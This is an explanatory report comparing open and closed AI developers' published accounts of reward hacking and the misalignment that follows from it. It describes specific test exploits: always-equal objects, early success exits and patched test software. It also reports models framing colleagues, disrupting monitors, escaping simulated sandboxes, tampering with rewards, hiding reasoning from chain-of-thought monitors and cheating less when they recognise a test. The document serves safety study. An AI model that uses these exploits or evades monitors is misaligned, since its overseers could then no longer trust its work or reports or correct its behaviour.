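Anthropic had found that learning to cheat in training can lead to unrelated misbehaviour, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether the same happens in open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports experiments on Olmo models with 7B and 32B parameters and on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models with 20B and 120B.

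The researchers trained on difficult programming-contest problems and planted three exploits. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test software so that it reported a pass. Passing the tests counted four times as much as using the right format.

The models learned about the exploits in one of two ways. In the prompted setting, the researchers described the exploits in the instructions and told the model not to use them. In the other setting, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

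All four models learned to cheat in the prompted setting under most KL penalty strengths. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers then ran four tests for other misbehaviour on the models that cheated. Two were sets of questions, and the other two gave the model a chance to disrupt a monitoring system or to frame a colleague.

| Model and setting | Open questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
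|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first seed | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second seed | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first seed | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second seed | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

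The prompted runs had no KL penalty and are among the most misaligned. Golechha and colleagues also give each model an overall score, which is 12.8% for the first seed of Olmo 7B. This is the sum of the four rates divided by six, so the score apparently still counts two dropped tests as zero. The separate rates are more informative because one scenario accounts for most of the misbehaviour.

The experiment is a partial reproduction, since cheating spread to some serious misbehaviour but not consistently across models and tests. The cause is also less certain in some runs. Olmo 7B drifted slightly toward misbehaviour even in a comparison run with the exploits disabled. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the synthetic documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. Olmo 32B still scored significantly higher after learning to cheat than in its comparison run, which is better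 evidence that the cheating contributed.

The researchers suggest several reasons why the effect was weaker than Anthropic's. Larger models might show a stronger effect. Three exploits are easy to memorize, so the models may have learned them without becoming more inclined to cheat in general. Open models may also associate cheating less strongly with being bad, or have too weak a sense of identity to conclude from their own cheating that they are bad. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

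Unexpectedly, Olmo models trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) more often cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, whereas models trained without the penalty tended to discuss the exploit openly. This finding rests on only a few runs, but it is a practical concern for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch reward hacking.

### Why some models were slow to learn exploits

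The non-profit research group EleutherAI had trouble getting its models to cheat at all. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether a program really solved the problem. The simplest exploit is to insert a certain phrase as a comment. The problem descriptions contain hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

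EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8B and 14B parameters. It varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts, but the models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheats were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier's tests had missed, which made them accidental false positives like Zhang's rather than the planted kind the experiment was about.

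The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

That difference may explain the slow reinforcement learning, since training can strengthen only what a policy already does some of the time. It also means that a failure to produce reward hacking in one model family is weak evidence that a verifier is safe for another. GPT-OSS generalized from EleutherAI's worked examples of exploits but did not learn to cheat from the UK institute's documents about them. EleutherAI planned to continue with reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS 20B, which would test whether a model that readily copies cheating from examples also learns it faster from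 reward alone.

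## What closed developers' accounts disclose and omit

In the summer of 2026, companies that keep their models closed began to say more about how training their coding agents goes wrong. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment. According to Fortune (2026), both companies named their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem.

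Open and closed developers' published accounts complement each other only in part. Open developers explain their reward rules and settings, and some release enough for outsiders to repeat the run. Closed developers train some of the strongest agents, so they may be able to say more about how often hacking occurs in that kind of training and how it affects a model's later behaviour.

### Anthropic's trouble with its own environments

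Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, 2026, is the fullest account of a production run from a closed developer. In February, the developers had discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, a habit it learned in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer and carried over to tasks that didn't. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

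Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviours and changed the environments. That is a better repair than stopping early, because it also deals with the flawed rewards. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the behaviours occurred before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how well it worked.

Anthropic had been building tools to detect reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking went unnoticed until late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, partly because a person had to judge each one the system flagged. Anthropic also discovered that in a fraction of runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. The company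 tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

In April they froze all changes to the production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze they flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. The percentage counts environments rather than rollouts, so an environment that the policy exploited once in a thousand attempts counts as much as one it exploited every time. Some of the flagged environments may have had no exploit at all.

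Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. Other developers can learn from this that a good monitor can fail if people overrule it.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments and modified the classifier to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI research from March 2025 on the danger that a policy will learn to misbehave in ways a monitor misses when the monitor's verdicts affect the reward. The Qwen team, which penalized flagged rollouts, faces the same problem. Anthropic does not explain its modification, though other developers could probably use it.

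### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments to see what might happen without these precautions. In some of these environments, the company's monitoring had caught a model hacking the reward during an actual training run. Reviewers doing quality checks had found that the others could be hacked.

The researchers then tested the trained model in simulated scenarios, some drawing on that summer's incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Another language model made up the result of each command, so the tested model could not affect any real system. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other simulated systems, including those of third parties. It would tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy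 a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

The researchers ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several public Claude models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change, but it does not isolate the effect of learning to hack. To isolate that effect, the team would also need to train a copy on repaired versions of the 80 environments, much as Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo 3 with different verifiers. Anthropic mentions no such run and gives no rates in its summary, but it describes the experiment at greater length in a companion post.

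All 80 environments in the experiment were hackable, whereas the developers flagged only a little over a tenth of the environments in the production mix, and that count includes all kinds of problems. The experiment shows that a large amount of reward hacking can make a model dangerous, but it doesn't show how much damage a few flawed environments do.

Anthropic suspects that leftover flaws in its environments contributed to the July incidents. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The public models behaved much better in the simulations than the deliberately trained one, yet Claude models gained access to real systems in July. Either the simulations lack something that mattered in those incidents, or the incidents had other causes. Anthropic says that cheating in training was not the only cause, and points to the test setup, in which prompts wrongly stated that Claude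 had no internet access.

The experiment follows one that Anthropic published in November 2025. Hu and colleagues cite the earlier experiment as evidence that reward hacking could lead a model to sabotage research. The UK AI Security Institute's partial reproduction of it used planted exploits. The 80 environments came from real training, so they better represent the flaws a production model encounters.

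### What OpenAI reports in a system card

A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next version, followed in November. In the Astra card's training section, which is a few sentences long, OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, but includes no reward rule, training prompts or verifier. Later in the card, OpenAI mentions that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, but doesn't give the size of the penalty or the method of detection.

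The card contains far more about the finished model. In one test, OpenAI used some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model earns credit by breaking into a target and retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI placed a second flag in the surrounding test system, which was easier to attack but off limits. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem without cheating 1.3% of the time.

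OpenAI did not train Astra on traps of this kind, so the result is some evidence that the effect of penalizing cheating carries over to new situations. But Sol and Astra differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show how much the penalties contributed.

A second test was closer to everyday use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had each model write the next turn, with another language model simulating most of the tools. A monitor then looked for misaligned behaviour and rated its severity:

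| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a flag of severity 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with a flag of severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Severity 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Milder flags became less common in some categories, including reward hacking. Minor misbehaviour was still not rare, since 13.62% of the tasks is about 7,400.

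The fall in flags may overstate the improvement. OpenAI judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. This matters less for the severe cases, because a monitor can often recognize a destructive action without seeing the model's reasoning, but reward hacking can be subtler. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra's reasoning gave a monitor less information than Sol's, even when both were equally short.

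The UK AI Security Institute's results, in the same card, qualify the zero on ExploitGym. In simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute could not tell whether Astra acted this way because it had noticed the setting was simulated.

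OpenAI also tracks how often its models reason about how they will be graded or monitored, which it calls metagaming. Metagaming rose slightly during Astra's training, by amounts that varied between datasets. OpenAI has published examples of such reasoning on its alignment blog, including a model's remark that "we only care about grade for this conversation". These excerpts show that a model takes its grader into account, but not which training reward, if any, taught it to.

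### Rates from tests of Claude

Anthropic's system cards also give hacking rates for finished models. According to the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Both rates were lower than those of earlier models. They measure how often the model cheats when it has no honest way to succeed, but because the problems were separate from the training environments, they do not measure how often training rewarded a hack.

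Outsiders can run similar tests, but a capable model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line added, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because the work took a couple of days and covers one environment. Still, any developer's low cheating rate on a test the model could recognize now needs a check of this kind.

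### The accounts side by side

The table compares four accounts from developers of open models with two from developers of closed models. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, represents the coding-agent reports. The entries for OpenAI refer to the card's sections on training, alignment and monitoring.

| Account | Reward rule | Training prompts | Verifier code | Reward beside a held-out evaluation | Sample outputs | Frequency of hacking | Repair and its effect | Effect on behaviour elsewhere |
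|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Yes | Released | Released | Yes, at several KL penalties | Nonsense that passed the checker | No | Stronger KL penalty, earlier checkpoint; effect on scores only | Benchmark scores |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes for reasoning; reward models withheld | Counts and subjects | No | One graph | No | No | At most 400 steps with preference rewards; no comparison run | Lower coding score in one run |
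| Olmo 3 | Yes | Released | Released | Yes, for single-domain and mixed runs | None of exploits | No | Mixed prompts; chat score held up | Benchmark scores |
| *The Verification Horizon* | In outline | Described | Described | Passes with and without suspicious behaviour | Seven behaviours described | 3.7% to 30.0% of rollouts, by behaviour | Monitor; flagged attempts fell from 37.8% to 1.3% | Similar benchmarks only |
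| Anthropic, August 2026 | One honesty reward mentioned | No | No | No | Described, not printed | Over 10% of environments flagged, for all faults | Rollback and month-long freeze; effect not measured | Severe misbehaviour in simulations, without rates |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Penalty for cheating mentioned | No | No | No | Excerpts of reasoning, flagged actions | Flags in simulated use, none for training rollouts | Fewer flags than the previous model; cause not isolated | Many tests, not linked to hacking in training |

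Ai2 released everything needed to repeat its reinforcement learning. Outsiders can copy the rules DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning rewards, but not the reward model behind its one graph of reward hacking. The Qwen team has released the weights of other models, but readers can't rerun the experiment from its paper.

Neither account from a closed developer includes the share of training rollouts that exploited a reward. The best figures for agent training come from Chinese developers of open-weight models. The Qwen team reports rates for seven behaviours, and Xiaomi reports the rate of confirmed hacks throughout its final runs.

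Closed developers do say more about later behaviour. Anthropic tested a stronger model for more serious misbehaviour than any open developer has, but its summary gives no rates, while the UK institute's study of Olmo and GPT-OSS gives one for each test. OpenAI reports many rates but doesn't connect them to particular rewards. Experiments on open models are still better for tracing a flaw from the reward that caused it to its effects on unrelated tasks, with numbers at each stage.

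Anthropic also describes how an organization fails to catch hacking, which was not part of the expectation. Dismissed flags and accidental training on the chain of thought are process failures that published verifier code would not have revealed.

### The case for withholding

A developer can reasonably regard its rewards and environments as among its most valuable property. DeepSeek credited nearly all of the post-training gains in V4.1-Flash to verifiable tasks and practice environments. A competitor who obtained such a collection would get much of the benefit without having to build it. Even from a reward rule alone, a competitor can learn what the developer found worth measuring.

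Developers can also argue that publishing a flaw helps others exploit it. Attackers might exploit a hole in a sandbox, and future models might exploit a weak grader if a published description of it ends up in their training data. The UK institute's experiment gives this argument some support, since both Olmo models learned to cheat after being trained on synthetic documents about the exploits.

Details of monitoring may be even more sensitive. OpenAI found that just telling Astra that its chain of thought was monitored could make it write much less there, which occasionally let it evade the monitor.

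These are good reasons to withhold details of environments still in use and of exactly how a monitor works. They are weaker for flaws a developer has already fixed, and they hardly apply to hacking rates.

### The case for publishing

Lewis Tunstall, the Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper, made the main argument on the other side. Unless developers share a large part of the training process, he told *Nature* in an article that Scientific American reprinted, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not." Hugging Face distributes open models and so benefits from openness, but the argument holds regardless of that interest. Astra's zero on the forbidden flag could reflect better rewards or a model that recognizes traps. Outsiders would judge the risk differently in each case, and they would need to see some of the training to tell which explanation is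 closer to the truth.

Tunstall called the peer review of R1 "a very welcome precedent" even though DeepSeek had not published its training data. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the same reporter that other firms should go through peer review too.

Publishing also helps the developer find mistakes. GitHub users spotted an exploit that Li and colleagues had missed in the CUDA-L1 programs. Outsiders who rated answers from Ai2's models found a loss of quality that Ai2 had not measured for Olmo 3.

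A company can instead give outside reviewers private access. Anthropic planned to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on a review of the summer's incidents. However, the terms of access can limit what reviewers are able to conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Because the time was short and Astra's output often included remarks that it was being tested, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

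### Details that would not give away a recipe

Closed developers could fill several of the gaps in the table at little commercial cost:

| Detail | What outsiders could learn | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts with a confirmed hack, at intervals through the run | Whether hacking grew as the policy improved | Almost nothing |
| Training reward beside a held-out score, both rescaled, with time as a percentage of the run | Whether the reward rose while real performance fell | Little, since the length of the run and the actual scores stay hidden |
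| The monitor's error rates on rollouts that people have labelled | How many hacks the published counts miss | Little, if the monitor's rules stay private |
| Hacking rate before and after each repair, including failed ones | Which repairs are worth copying | The general type of repair |
| A few environments that the developer has retired | Whether other verifiers share the flaw | Some of the developer's task design |

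Other developers have already shown that the disclosures in the first and fourth rows are practical. Xiaomi published a graph of confirmed hacks over its final runs, and the Qwen team reported results with and without its monitor. Releasing a retired environment, as in the last row, is the riskiest because it may resemble environments still in use, but it would also let outsiders test a real verifier.

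The most useful addition to Anthropic's account might be the number of dismissed flags that later turned out to be correct. Publishing it would help other developers decide how far to trust human review, without revealing anything about the tasks.

Closed developers can also share a method after testing it on small models. Anthropic's alignment blog features work by Hu and colleagues, whose team included one Anthropic researcher and released its code. When a monitor flags a rollout as a hack, their method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters instead of penalizing the rollout. The developers delete those parameters after training. In the team's experiments, this could prevent even hacks the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the task. The team tested only small models and simple monitors, so it is unknown whether GRAFT would work in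 a production run.

### Silence and scale

An account that mentions no reward hacking may come from a developer that had none, did not look for it, or chose not to publish what it found. Sonnet 3.7's developers did not notice its habit until late in training. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. That month it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

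Comparing companies by the number of problems they report would penalize the ones that look hardest, because a company that reviews every environment will find more flaws than one that checks a sample. The flags on more than 10% of Anthropic's environments are therefore not evidence that its environments are worse than those of a developer that reports nothing.

It is equally risky to compare rates from open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with rates from frontier systems, because the models differ in ability, tools, rewards and amount of reinforcement learning. A recent attempt to carry a result from one group to the other failed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a test for models that prioritize pleasing their grader over doing the task. The researchers use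 synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader favors one thing and that another authority, such as the user or the law, favors something else. They apply the test to checkpoints from different points in reinforcement learning and see which preference the model follows.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried this on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Ai2's release made the attempt possible, and vigji published the code, documents and outputs so others can check it. The result is reassuring about Olmo 3, but it does not refute the OpenAI finding, because Olmo may be too small, or may have had too little reinforcement learning, to develop the tendency.

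There is also no simple way to correct for model size. On Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, GPT-5 took the shortcut far less often than the weaker GPT-5 nano, probably because it could find the real rule. Huang and colleagues, however, suspected that the policy in their own run was too weak to discover a flaw that the judge certainly had. A stronger model is better at finding both the honest solution and the exploit, so whether it hacks more or less than a smaller model depends on which of the two the smaller model couldn't find.
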